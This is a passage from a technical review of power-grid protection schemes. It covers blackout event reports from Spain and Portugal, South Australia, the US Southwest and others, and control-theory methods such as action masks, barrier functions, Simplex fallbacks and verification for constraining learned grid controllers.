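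*Design of dependable and secure system integrity protection schemes* (Panteli, Crossley and Fitch, 2015) starts from the desired dependability and security and finds the shortest acceptable average time to each kind of failure for every component. It uses minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults that defeat a scheme. If two duplicate controllers share a battery, failure of both controllers is one cut set and failure of the battery is another.

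According to the 2015 paper, most schemes are fully duplicated because designers have traditionally emphasized dependability, but preventing false trips becomes more important as grids grow more complex. Whether a second controller is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of failure does. Suppose a real emergency occurs once every five years, each controller fails to act with probability 0.01, and each causes one false trip per century. A second controller then prevents about 0.002 missed actions a year and adds 0.01 false trips a year. Leaving aside its price, it reduces total harm only if a missed action is more than about five times as harmful as a false trip. A scheme that prevents a regional blackout would easily meet that condition, but one that prevents a brief overload might not.

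Grid companies might not do this calculation before they add a scheme. *System Integrity Protection Schemes in the Nordics* (Malmer, Samuelsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of and interviews with Nordic grid companies and industry experts. Few respondents assessed probabilities beforehand, and only Energinet, the Danish grid operator, reported a cost-benefit analysis. The consultancy DNV considered it generally worse for a scheme to fail to act than to act when it shouldn't, which supports the traditional emphasis on dependability.

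The survey also found risks other than equipment failure. Norway's grid operator, Statnett, has hundreds of schemes and changes their settings about 2,000 times a year. If one change in 1,000 were wrong, Statnett would introduce two errors a year even if its equipment never failed. Finland's operator, Fingrid, described an old scheme that no longer suits the grid and is being dismantled. Malmer and colleagues warn that companies may hesitate to remove a scheme they don't understand well, in case it still does something vital.

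Engineers would have trouble assigning a failure rate to a learned controller in a fault tree. They can estimate a relay's rate from years of service records, but a neural network makes mistakes in situations it was poorly trained for, not because of wear. Testers could instead run many independent trials. About 300 without an error would show with 95% confidence that the error probability is below 0.01, and about 30,000 would show that it is below 0.0001. A simulator can run that many, but the estimate would apply only to the mix of emergencies in the trials. Testers would also have to repeat the trials after any retraining.

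## Event reports: when limited schemes worked, fell short or did harm

An automatic scheme with no faulty parts can still fail to save the grid if its designers prepared it for a different emergency. This happened in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, when load shedding equipment followed its settings but both mainland grids collapsed.

### A voltage cascade in Spain and Portugal

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, convened 49 experts to investigate the April 2025 blackout. Its summary page, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years. The blackout was also the first on the continental grid in which generators disconnected one after another as voltage rose.

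In the half hour before the blackout, power began to swing back and forth between Spain and the rest of Europe. Operators damped these oscillations by cutting exports and connecting extra lines. Both steps reduced the load on the lines, and lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) notes that such measures can also reduce the grid's remaining ability to control voltage.

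Spain's wind and solar plants made the voltage rise worse. Most of them absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation that had been absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, reports in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) that voltage at the nearby 400-kilovolt substation rose from less than 418 to 424 kilovolts.

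Another 727 MW disconnected 19 seconds later, and 928 MW more followed within about two seconds, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Each loss raised the voltage and caused more plants to disconnect.

The relays that disconnected these plants were limited schemes too. Each monitored voltage at one place and could disconnect only the equipment it protected. Red Eléctrica considers the Granada trip incorrect because voltage at the connection to the transmission grid was within limits. It infers that a transformer adjusted too slowly, so voltage rose on the plant's side.

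Red Eléctrica had an interest in finding fault with the plants, but the experts also found relays set below the required levels. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that some tripped without delay. The experts criticized the rules too, which let Spain's 400-kilovolt grid reach 435 kilovolts but required some plants to stay connected only up to that level. A reviewer checking one relay at a time could have found the wrong settings, but not the risk that many correctly set relays would trip together.

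### Eight shedding steps in two seconds

Spain's load shedding relays respond to frequency, so they did nothing while voltage alone was rising. CNMC's *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026), from the Spanish energy regulator, lists eight steps. The first two disconnect pumps that store energy by moving water uphill, and the other six disconnect customers. A Spanish government committee worked out when frequency crossed each threshold:

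| Threshold | Seconds after the first crossing | Load the step disconnects | Recorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.5 Hz | 0 | Pumps | Pumps start to disconnect 0.06 seconds later |
| 49.3 Hz | 0.32 | Pumps | 2,037 MW off after both pump steps |
| 49.0 Hz | 0.42 | Customers | |
| 48.8 Hz | 0.58 | Customers | |
| 48.6 Hz | 0.82 | Customers | 1,402.5 MW of large customers off by this step |
| 48.4 Hz | 1.20 | Customers | |
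| 48.2 Hz | 1.64 | Customers | |
| 48.0 Hz | 1.86 | Customers | Fall in frequency slows for about half a second |

The recorded total is about 3,440 MW. The government's figure of 2,037 MW includes 588 MW from the second pump step. Red Eléctrica gives about 2,000 MW for the first step and adds the 588 MW to it, so it may have counted the second step twice. Local distribution companies also disconnected customers, but they did not tell Red Eléctrica how much load each step disconnected or when.

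Frequency fell by an average of about 0.8 Hz per second between the first and last thresholds, which gave the relays time to act. Red Eléctrica found that all the active relays on the transmission network tripped at the correct frequency and within the required time, but it lacked the data to judge those on the distribution networks. The ENTSO-E experts later concluded that the defence plans in both countries had performed as required.

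The recorded shedding exceeded the 2,010 MW lost in the first three groups of trips. But high voltage kept disconnecting more plants, and Spain was losing support from France. Net imports from France peaked at 3,807 MW about half a second before frequency reached the first shedding threshold. The Spanish grid then fell out of step with the French one, and that support disappeared.

The controller on the direct-current link with France added to the shortage. Operators had set it to hold a constant flow because this helps damp oscillations. The link kept sending 1,000 MW to France after the alternating-current lines had opened, which offset nearly a third of the recorded load shedding. It had no automatic response to low frequency, and Red Eléctrica now recommends adding one. A reviewer can easily check a fixed output, but someone also has to decide when the controller should stop holding it.

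### Whether load shedding raised the voltage

Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines that supplied them, which tends to raise voltage. Red Eléctrica concludes that this happened and spread the voltage problem into northern Spain, while CNMC considers it only a possibility. Neither organization calculates how much of the rise came from load shedding, and the missing distribution data would make that difficult.

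The cascade started before shedding did, however. One plant disconnected 1.8 seconds before frequency reached the first shedding threshold. The voltage was 443.8 kilovolts, higher than plants on that network had to withstand.

Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, compares the blackout with a near collapse in Spain in December 2001. In 2001, high demand pulled voltage down, so shedding load helped. In 2025, voltage was rising as load fell, so shedding load could make the problem worse.

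Blocking the relays whenever voltage was high would have made frequency fall faster, because the grid was also short of power. Spain could have lowered voltage without disconnecting anyone by using shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. But control room staff had to switch the reactors by hand, and they had disconnected some when the oscillations pulled voltage down. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.

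An automatic scheme would have had 19 seconds to connect reactors between the Granada trip and the next large loss. It could have been as limited as a load shedding relay, triggered by high voltage and able only to connect a reactor. Relying on human action was therefore a harmful limit in this case, but removing it would not have required a controller with broad authority.

Simulations suggest that better voltage control would have helped. The ENTSO-E experts found that larger reserves of reactive power control could have prevented the cascade, but more spinning mass would not have kept Spain's grid synchronized with France's. Rouco estimated that the grid could lose 1,268 MW of generation before voltage collapsed at one southern substation. Reversing the line and reactor switching of the previous half hour would have raised this limit to 2,964 MW.

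Those switching actions had also helped stop the oscillations, so operators could not have reversed them without risk. Endesa and Iberdrola, two companies that own power plants, commissioned Rouco's study. It places more responsibility on the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, than the operator's own report does.

### What the investigators recommended

ENTSO-E's experts make several voluntary recommendations. They want defence plans to detect fast voltage changes and respond before the usual measures fail, and they recommend automatic control of shunt reactors. For load shedding, they suggest blocking the relays on feeders that export power, as South Australia already does. They also want operators to see power flows down to individual feeders in real time, and grid companies and power producers to practise emergencies together.

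CNMC wants planners to test the load shedding plan against widespread high voltage. They would check, for example, whether a block of customers includes solar plants that are absorbing reactive power. Disconnecting that block could raise voltage both by unloading lines and by removing the plants' absorption.

A learned controller that could shed load would need the same test. A cap on the megawatts it may disconnect would not stop it from raising voltage. If a runtime filter enforced limits on both voltage and frequency, engineers would also have to decide which limit takes priority when no available action satisfies both.

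### Relays that protected the neighbours

The relays on Spain's borders succeeded at a narrower task. Those on the alternating-current lines to France detected that the two grids had fallen out of step and opened the lines. The rest of Europe had no significant trouble, apart from a brief disturbance in a small area of southern France. Low-frequency relays in Morocco also disconnected that country from Spain.

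These actions did not help Spain, which lost 314 MW of support from Morocco, but they kept France and Morocco energized, so both could help with the recovery. France was supplying voltage to a Spanish substation by 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, and Morocco followed at 13:04.

Similar relays could not easily have isolated the affected part of Spain. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) states that the defence system cannot isolate this kind of incident. Engineers knew exactly which lines to open at the border, but the company's fuller report explains that Spain's lines form a dense mesh and that nobody can know in advance which substations a voltage cascade will reach. Any part cut off from the rest might also collapse because it had too much or too little generation.

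### South Australia: too little time

On 28 September 2016, load shedding relays in South Australia had much less time to act. Storms damaged transmission lines and caused a series of voltage dips. Nine wind farms cut their output by a total of 456 MW because their controls tolerated only a set number of dips in a short period. AEMO had not known about this setting. The state drew the missing power through its main link with Victoria until the two grids began to fall out of step and relays opened the link.

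South Australia was then so short of power that frequency fell by about 6 Hz per second. Load shedding was set to start at 49 Hz, and generators could not be expected to keep running for long below 47 Hz. At that rate, frequency drops from 49 Hz to 47 Hz in about a third of a second. The relays and breakers could not disconnect enough load in time, and about 850,000 customers lost power.

Permission to shed more load would not have solved this problem. The relays had little warning from the frequency until the state had already separated, so the extra load would also have come off too late. The limit on voltage dips did more direct harm. It protected individual turbines, but it made several wind farms reduce output at almost the same time.

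The state later added a System Integrity Protection Scheme that acts before separation. It monitors the link with Victoria for signs that the two grids are about to fall out of step. It first orders batteries to supply power and then, if necessary, sheds a block of load. If neither step works, it opens the link in a controlled way. Earlier detection gives the scheme more time to act, but may lead it to disconnect customers during a disturbance that would have passed without load shedding.

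South Australia survived another separation on 12 November 2022, when a storm brought down a transmission tower. Most of the state ran as a separate grid for about a week, and operators curtailed rooftop solar to balance supply and demand.

The new scheme cannot explain this. It is designed to prevent a shortage of power from pulling the two grids out of step, but it cannot keep a link working after a tower has fallen. Other conditions had also changed, including the wind farms' settings and the number of batteries, so the two events do not provide a clean comparison with and without the scheme.

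### The US Southwest: schemes that worked against each other

On 8 September 2011, the loss of one 500-kilovolt line in Arizona led to a blackout within eleven minutes. About 2.7 million customers lost power in southern California, Arizona and northern Mexico. FERC and NERC investigated jointly and found that automatic schemes with different purposes had worsened the conditions in which the others operated.

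After the first line tripped, its power shifted to other routes and overloaded equipment along them. When a line near the Imperial Valley substation, east of San Diego, became overloaded, the RAS protecting it tripped generation in Mexico and then opened the line. This removed the overload but left the San Diego area with less supply, so the area drew more power from the north through lines at the San Onofre nuclear plant.

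A second scheme was set to open those northern lines if their total current exceeded 8,000 amperes. When it opened them, it cut San Diego and its neighbours off from their remaining large source of power. Load shedding relays disconnected customers in the isolated area but could not restore the balance between supply and demand, and the area collapsed.

Each scheme responded to its own trigger with an action its designers had allowed, but the combination caused harm. The investigators found that nobody had studied how the San Onofre scheme would affect the wider grid. NERC's single-component tests would not have revealed the problem, because it did not depend on a faulty component.

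NERC's current standard also requires planners to check whether a RAS interacts badly with other schemes, protection or controls. This is a large task because the 282 schemes that Henneberg and Erwin counted in the West form 39,621 possible pairs. Planners can rule out most pairs because the schemes are far apart or respond to unrelated events, but some interactions involve three or more schemes.

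A learned controller would be harder to include in these studies unless an outside limit capped its actions. If the controller could never trip more than 300 MW, for instance, planners could simulate losing 300 MW alongside the actions of nearby schemes. They would also need to test cases in which the controller did nothing, or acted just before another scheme.

### Load shedding that stopped the fall

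Schemes also interact in events that end well. Costa Rica shares a grid with its Central American neighbours, which can draw support from Mexico. *Informe de evento*, from the Costa Rican grid operator Grupo ICE, describes how a gas supply fault on 28 April 2026 tripped 495 MW of generation in Panama. An automatic scheme then opened the link between Guatemala and Mexico.

One scheme opened the link to protect it, which cut off Mexico's support and increased the shortage. Frequency in Costa Rica fell to 59.29 Hz, and the first stage of load shedding, a separate scheme, disconnected eleven circuits to help correct the shortage.

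Two years earlier, a smaller loss of generation caused more load shedding. Grupo ICE's *Informe de evento* for 29 April 2024 records a loss of 360 MW in Panama and the same separation from Mexico. Frequency fell to 59.013 Hz, and the first two stages operated. The difference illustrates why relays respond to frequency instead of to the size of the failed plant.

Great Britain had a similar partial success on 9 August 2019. After a lightning strike, a large offshore wind farm, a gas plant and many small generators lost output. The combined loss of almost 1,900 MW exceeded the available reserves. Frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and the first stage of load shedding disconnected about 1.1 million customers. Frequency returned to normal within minutes, and the distribution companies reconnected everyone in less than an hour.

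The relays' first stage should have removed about 5% of demand, but it disconnected less, and some of the feeders had small generators on them, which reduced the relief further. Together with the reserves, the stage was still large enough to stop the fall in frequency, and its fixed size left most customers connected. If the shortage had been greater, the missing relief might have caused a second stage to operate and disconnect more people.

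### Counting operations

None of these investigations provides a failure rate for remedial action schemes (RAS). Calculating one requires the number of failures and a measure of the opportunities for failure, which is the number of real emergencies for missed actions and the time the schemes were armed for false actions. NERC's standard helps with counting failures because it requires owners to analyse each RAS operation and each failure to operate when expected.

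The choice of denominator makes a large difference. Suppose the 552 North American schemes operated 60 times in a year and 12 of those operations were false. Then 20% of operations would be false, and there would be about two false operations per 100 schemes. If the schemes were armed only a tenth of the time, there would be about 22 false operations per 100 years of armed service. All three figures would be correct, but only the last measures how often an armed scheme acts by mistake.

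The number of violations counted also depends on how a violation is defined. According to *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), which reproduces part of the experts' report, voltage in Spain stayed more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds. Europe's incident scale records a high-voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so a researcher counting violations would find none in Spain before the blackout, even though high voltage caused it.

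When an automatic scheme works, there is seldom a public investigation, so collections of blackout reports make these schemes look less effective than they are. Grupo ICE helps correct this by reporting on smaller events, such as one in its 2026 report in which Costa Rica disconnected only eleven circuits.

Event reports also cannot show what a controller with more freedom would have done. In Spain it might have connected the spare reactors in time, or it might have shed more load and raised the voltage further. Investigators can replay the event in a simulator, but they may not know all the starting conditions. Shortly before the blackout, Red Eléctrica detected an unexpected rise of about 845 MW in demand on its network. It attributed nearly 700 MW of this to lost output from small generators it could not observe, including rooftop solar.

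## Control theory: limits that can be enforced on a learned controller

Engineers can limit a learned controller without understanding its weights if they put the limit between the controller and the equipment. They can then prove that certain things will not happen, whatever the training produced, as long as some conditions hold. For the simplest limits, the only condition is that the equipment carries out its commands. Limits that protect lines, voltage and frequency also need a correct model of the grid, accurate measurements, fast computation and at least one safe action still available.

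### Removing forbidden actions

A controller that chooses from a fixed list of actions usually gives each one a probability. An action mask sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero before the controller chooses. Suppose a network assigns 0.6 to opening a line, 0.3 to lowering a plant's output and 0.1 to doing nothing. If the mask forbids opening the line, the other two probabilities are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.25. The controller cannot open that line, whatever probability the network assigned to opening it.

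*Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) describes a controller that relieves overloads by switching lines and rearranging substation connections. The controller has 209 possible actions on a test grid with 14 substations and 66,978 on one with 36. A mask removes any action that is not feasible at that moment. The controller also stays inactive until the highest line loading reaches a threshold. This arming condition is outside the neural network, and a reviewer can check it by reading one number.

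A mask prevents forbidden actions, but the permitted ones may still do harm. For example, opening a feeder can remove more solar power than demand. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, describes stricter masks that leave only provably safe actions, but these need an efficient way to find enough safe actions in every state. On a grid, this generally means simulating each candidate action. Dogoulis and Cordy's exhaustive simulation averaged 184 milliseconds per step on the larger grid, about nine times the 20 milliseconds available to the Jim Bridger controllers. Decisions during an overload probably took much longer, because the average seems to include steps with nothing to test.

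A second neural network, which shortlists the actions it predicts are most promising, cut the average to 0.9 milliseconds. Its predictions can be wrong, so a shortlisted action may still be unsafe.

### Moving an order to the nearest allowed value

Projection suits controllers whose outputs are numbers, such as megawatts. It replaces each proposal with the closest allowed value:

*output = the allowed value with the smallest (value − proposal)²*

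Suppose automatic generation control may move a plant between 130 and 170 MW, at no more than 4 MW per minute. The plant is at 160 MW and receives one order a minute, so the next order must be between 156 and 164 MW. If a learned controller proposes 180 MW, projection reduces this to 164 MW. A reviewer can check the rule without a model of the grid, but the ramp limit depends on an accurate reading of the plant's current output.

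The limits can also conflict, leaving no allowed output. If the base point suddenly drops and the permitted range becomes 80 to 120 MW, a plant at 160 MW cannot reach that range within a minute. The designers need to decide in advance which limit to relax. Here they would probably keep the ramp limit and order 156 MW.

Limiting each plant separately can unbalance supply and demand. Suppose a controller tries to relieve a line by raising plant A by 30 MW and lowering plant B by 30 MW, but A can rise by only 10 MW. Separate limits produce changes of +10 and −30 MW, which leave the grid 20 MW short. If the projection also requires the changes to add up to zero, the nearest allowed pair is +10 and −10 MW. This keeps the grid balanced but provides only a third of the intended relief.

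Finding the nearest allowed point can take too long when there are many outputs and complicated limits. *FAITH* (2026) trains a second network to approximate that point, but the corrected action satisfies the learned safety condition only to within learning errors. A final step clips each output to its fixed range, so these simplest limits still hold.

Projection works directly only on quantities that the controller sets. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, note that engineers can clamp a generator's set point, but voltages and line flows result from everything happening on the grid. *Distributed Frequency Control for Multi-Area Power Systems Considering Transient Frequency Safety* (2025) follows the same division, using projection to enforce generating capacity and barrier functions to keep frequency within bounds.

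### Simulating each proposal

A runtime filter can keep line flows within limits by predicting the effect of each proposed action before it is carried out. The filter in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) simulates one step ahead and blocks any action that would push a line's loading above 0.98. According to the appendix, the controller then does nothing for that step, but the main text describes a search for a nearby safe action, so a reviewer would have to ask which version the software contains. The paper is more useful as an example of the design than as evidence of its benefit, because the unfiltered policy survived just as long on the largest test grid.

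The rule in the appendix, read literally, fails when a line is already overloaded. If the loading is 1.2 and a proposal would lower it to 1.05, the filter blocks the proposal because 1.05 is above 0.98, even though doing nothing would leave the loading at 1.2. A better filter would compare each proposal with the result of doing nothing and let improvements through.

The prediction also has to match the real grid. Suppose a filter's model shows two parallel lines in service, each rated at 1,000 MW, but one is out for maintenance. The other is carrying 1,000 MW, and a proposed action would add 200 MW. The filter predicts that each line will carry 0.6 of its rating and approves the action, but the one line in service ends up carrying 1.2 times its rating. Malik's filter avoids this error because it predicts with the simulator's own model of the test grid. Malik acknowledges that a real grid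 would need a fast substitute model or conservative approximations.

### How a safe step can lead to a trap

Even a perfect one-step prediction is not enough. Suppose a line rated at 1,000 MW is carrying 900 MW to a town, where a battery holds 50 MWh. The controller proposes to discharge the whole battery over the next hour, which would lower the flow to 850 MW. The filter predicts a loading of 0.85 and allows the discharge.

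An hour later, demand rises by 130 MW and the line has to carry 1,030 MW. The battery is empty, so the controller can't prevent an overload unless it has another way to reduce the flow. If it had done nothing in the first hour, the battery could have held the flow at 980 MW in the second.

The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that a controller that meets a limit now may be unable to meet it later. Safety depends on staying inside a control invariant set, a set of states from each of which some permitted action keeps the system in the set. In the example, a loading of 0.85 with an empty battery is within the line's limit but outside this set.

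Engineers can calculate the largest such set by dividing every variable into levels and working backwards from the violations. The computation grows exponentially with the number of variables, and a grid has far too many for this method.

A predictive safety filter approves a proposal only if it can find a plan for the next several steps that respects every limit and ends in a small region already known to be safe, so it doesn't have to calculate the whole set. A two-hour plan would have kept the battery charged if the forecast had included the rise in demand. If the forecast rise had been only 80 MW, the filter would still have approved the discharge. Looking further ahead takes more computation and depends on a longer forecast.

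### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

A control barrier condition restricts how much of the remaining safety margin a controller may use in one step. Let *h* be 1 minus the line loading, so that *h* is positive below the limit and zero at it. The condition is:

*h(next) ≥ (1 − g) × h(now)*

The constant *g* is greater than 0 and at most 1. At a loading of 0.90, *h* is 0.10. With *g* = 0.3, the next *h* must be at least 0.07, so the next loading can be at most 0.93. If the loading rises to its limit each time, the next two limits are 0.951 and about 0.966. The loading can approach 1 but never pass it, because multiplying a positive margin by 0.7 leaves a positive margin.

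| *g* | Highest loading after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.919 | 0.941 |
| 0.3 | 0.930 | 0.951 | 0.983 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With *g* = 1, the condition is the same as a one-step filter with a loading limit of 1. A smaller *g* leaves more time to react but blocks some harmless moves. For example, at a loading of 0.50 and *g* = 0.3, the controller could not raise the loading to 0.70 in one step.

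The formula also works for a line that is already overloaded. At a loading of 1.2, *h* is −0.2, so the next loading may be at most 1.14. The formula therefore allows the proposal that Malik's rule would have blocked, which lowers the loading to 1.05.

A barrier filter normally chooses the action closest to the controller's proposal that meets the condition. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) points out that the smallest correction now may require larger ones later. The calculation is easy if the grid model is linear and the controller adjusts power output, but the step-by-step version is generally a nonconvex problem, according to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026). A solver may settle on a suboptimal answer or take too long to find any.

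### When the barrier guarantee fails

*Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) states the guarantee that a system starting within the limit stays there if the controller meets the condition at every step. But *h* counts as a barrier function only if every state within the limit has a permitted action that meets the condition.

The battery example breaks this requirement. After the first hour *h* is 0.15, so the next loading may be at most 0.895, but the controller can get it no lower than 1.03. To prevent this, the designers would have to include the battery's stored energy in *h*. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) describes another remedy, approving only states from which a chosen backup policy can reach safety.

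The sudden loss of a line causes a similar failure. In the two-line example, losing one line raises the loading of the other from 0.75 to 1.5 in a single step. The designers could instead base *h* on the loading that would follow the loss. The filter would then hold the combined flow to 1,000 MW, unless the designers could count on a remedial action scheme (RAS) to trip generation.

Small errors in the model add up. Suppose the filter uses *g* = 0.3 and underestimates the next loading by 0.01 every time. Starting from 0.90, the real loading could rise to 0.940, 0.968, 0.988 and then 1.001. The excess over 1 levels off at the error divided by *g*, or about 0.033. Designers can allow for this by setting the limit in *h* at 0.967 instead of 1. A smaller *g* increases the possible excess, even though it looks more cautious. With *g* = 0.1, the excess could reach 0.1.

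Work on grid frequency has produced the same kind of qualified guarantee. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, design filters that adjust the power from inverters after a sudden imbalance. The ideal version keeps frequency within its limits in the simplified model behind the design, but needs information from the whole grid and a central computer. Their practical version uses only the frequency and its rate of change at each inverter. They prove a bound on how far the grid can drift from the ideal case, given the filter's speed, changes in load and errors in the frequency estimates. This limits the size of any frequency violation but does not rule one out. They separately analyse the case of an inverter already at full output, which cannot add power.

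*Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) adds voltage limits, which earlier barrier methods for grids mostly left out. It combines the filter with an offline calculation that encloses every path the grid could take under a stated range of disturbances. The proof assumes that loads and renewable output change smoothly, at bounded rates, and it does not cover moments when equipment switches or reaches a hard limit. Much of the 2025 collapse in Spain consisted of plants disconnecting abruptly, which is outside these assumptions.

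Barrier filters might also address a gap in automatic generation control, whose error signal does not include line loading. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) proposes research into a filter that changes the control signals when they would overload a line. The paper also warns that calculating a rate of change from a frequency estimate can amplify measurement noise.

### Switching to a fallback in time

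The Simplex design gives full control to another controller when the learned one becomes unsafe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the design's main parts as a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simpler backup, and a monitor that triggers the switch. The backup can perform worse than the main controller, but it must keep the system safe from the moment it takes over.

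The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback before the limit is violated. Suppose the flow on a line with a 1,000 MW limit is rising by 50 MW per minute, and the fallback needs two minutes before it begins to lower the flow. If the monitor switches at 900 MW, the flow peaks at 1,000 MW. If it switches at 950 MW, the flow peaks at 1,050 MW, even though the line was within its limit when the monitor switched. A monitor that checks only once a minute has to switch whenever the flow is above 850 MW, because the flow could pass 900 MW before the next check.

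Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, call a state recoverable if the fallback controller can take over from that state and keep the system safe from then on. Their monitor switches to the fallback if the proposed action could cause a safety violation during the next control period or leave the system in an unrecoverable state at the end of it. They prove that a system that starts in a recoverable state stays safe under this rule.

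They applied the design to the voltage of a solar inverter in a simulated microgrid, a small local grid. The learned controller was a neural network with four hidden layers of 128 neurons, and the fallback was a conventional droop controller, which adjusts its output in proportion to the error. To test the monitor, they replaced the learned controller with a faulty one that kept raising the voltage. On average, the monitor switched to the fallback about three control periods, or 9 milliseconds, before a violation would have occurred, when the voltage was 0.46% below its limit. In that set-up, the equations used in the proof differed from the detailed simulator by at most 0.08%, so the margin was large enough to cover the difference.

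Round-trip communication with the neural network took 4.3 milliseconds, longer than the 3.2-millisecond control period, so each of its actions arrived one period late. The monitor ran inside the simulator and did not have this delay. On a real grid, the monitor and fallback would also need to be close to the equipment they protect.

A fallback is harder to find for a whole transmission grid than for one inverter, because no single action is always safe. A conventional remedial action scheme (RAS) could be the fallback for the contingencies its designers studied. The learned controller could then try to relieve an overload with smaller adjustments, and the RAS would trip generation if time ran short. But the learned controller would have to leave the RAS enough generation to trip.

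Researchers disagree about whether engineers must verify the fallback in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace advance verification, which allows a fallback too complicated to verify. The monitor must then finish its checks on time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes monitors that calculate the system's possible future states within a fixed computing budget. If the calculation runs out of time, the monitor has no proof that continuing is safe and should switch to the fallback.

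Such monitors can also intervene too often. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that some check only whether the fallback could take over after a fixed interval. Suppose relieving a line takes two switching moves, and the fallback would work after both but not after the first. Such a monitor would block the first move, even though the full sequence would have been safe.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) notes that in the original Simplex design, the fallback stays in control permanently once it takes over. The paper adds a way to return control to the network and retrain it after a mistake. Retraining does not invalidate the safety proof, because the proof assumes nothing about the network. Damare and colleagues return control only when the system is likely to stay safe for several periods, which prevents rapid switching between the network and the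 fallback.

### Verifying the network itself

Verification means trying to prove that a network's output obeys a limit for every input in a stated range. A simple method calculates the range of possible values one layer at a time. Suppose an input *x* is between 1 and 2, one neuron outputs *x*, another outputs *x* − 1, and the network subtracts the second from the first. The output is always 1. But a program that tracks only ranges subtracts a number between 0 and 1 from a number between 1 and 2, which gives a range of 0 to 2. It cannot prove that the output stays below 1.6.

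Splitting the input range in half proves the limit. If *x* is between 1 and 1.5, the calculated answer is between 0.5 and 1.5, and the upper half of the range gives the same bounds. The verification program α,β-CROWN combines such splitting with tighter bounds that account for how the neurons depend on the input. It ends with a proof, a counterexample or, if it runs out of time, no result.

Giraud and colleagues used this method on networks that estimate the cheapest safe operating point of a grid. Their results show what size of problem the method can handle, although these networks do not control the grid continuously. By penalizing the worst case during training, the researchers eliminated all verified line-flow violations on a 57-bus grid (a bus is a point where lines, plants or customers connect). On a 793-bus grid, they reduced the bound on the worst voltage violation from 53 times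 the normal voltage to 0.35 times, which is still far too large because normal limits allow a deviation of only about 0.05 times.

The largest violation in 5,000 test cases on the same grid exceeded the limit by 0.05 times normal voltage. The true worst case is therefore between 0.05 and the verification bound of 0.35. Testing may have missed it, and the bound may be too pessimistic.

The proof also applies only to the voltages the network predicts. On the 793-bus grid, those voltages matched active power demand at individual points with only about 85% accuracy, so real line flows could differ from the verified ones. Giraud and colleagues' other type of network produces generator settings, and a conventional program then calculates flows that match demand exactly. But their verification method cannot be applied to that program, so it cannot bound the flows.

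Verifying a controller that acts repeatedly is harder, because each output changes the next input. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to express such problems for the verifier, for example as a check that a barrier condition holds throughout a region. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) reports that verification takes significantly more work as the power system gets larger. Its method uses formal proofs for small systems but only samples the possible states of medium-sized ones.

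### Building stability into the controller

Some designs restrict the neural network in advance so that the grid it controls is stable. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2020) requires each controller to make no correction when frequency is normal and never to weaken its response as the deviation grows. The paper proves that these two properties make the grid model locally stable, meaning that it returns to normal after disturbances that are not too large. In its simulations, neural networks trained without the restriction could lead to instability. The restriction makes review easier, but such a controller could not hold back its response to avoid overloading a nearby line.

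In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include the stability proof in the training. They train a network to copy the decisions of a slower optimization program while also searching for a Lyapunov function. This function measures the system's distance from normal and must fall at every step, somewhat like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If the search succeeds, the network is stable in the simplified model used for training.

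A stable grid can still go outside its frequency limits. If the frequency dips to 59.4 Hz and then returns to 60, the grid is stable, but the dip may already have triggered load shedding relays set to 59.5 Hz. In the simplified model, some of Kamal and colleagues' frequency curves fell slightly below the limit because the network did not copy the optimizer perfectly. They argue that these brief dips usually end before a relay's delay runs out, and that engineers could set a stricter limit in training. They also added a deadband after the network to suppress small false corrections. The stability conditions do not include the deadband, so a reviewer would have to check its effect separately.

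The table compares the sizes reached in the recent grid work.

| Work | What the mathematics covers | Test grid | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giraud and colleagues | Worst-case output for any demand in a set range | 57 to 793 buses | Three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons each |
| Kamal and colleagues | Stability of a simplified model | 33-node microgrid | One for each controlled pair of a diesel generator and a wind turbine |
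| Albustami and colleagues | Frequency and voltage limits under smooth disturbances | Up to 39 buses | None required; the filter can adjust any controller |
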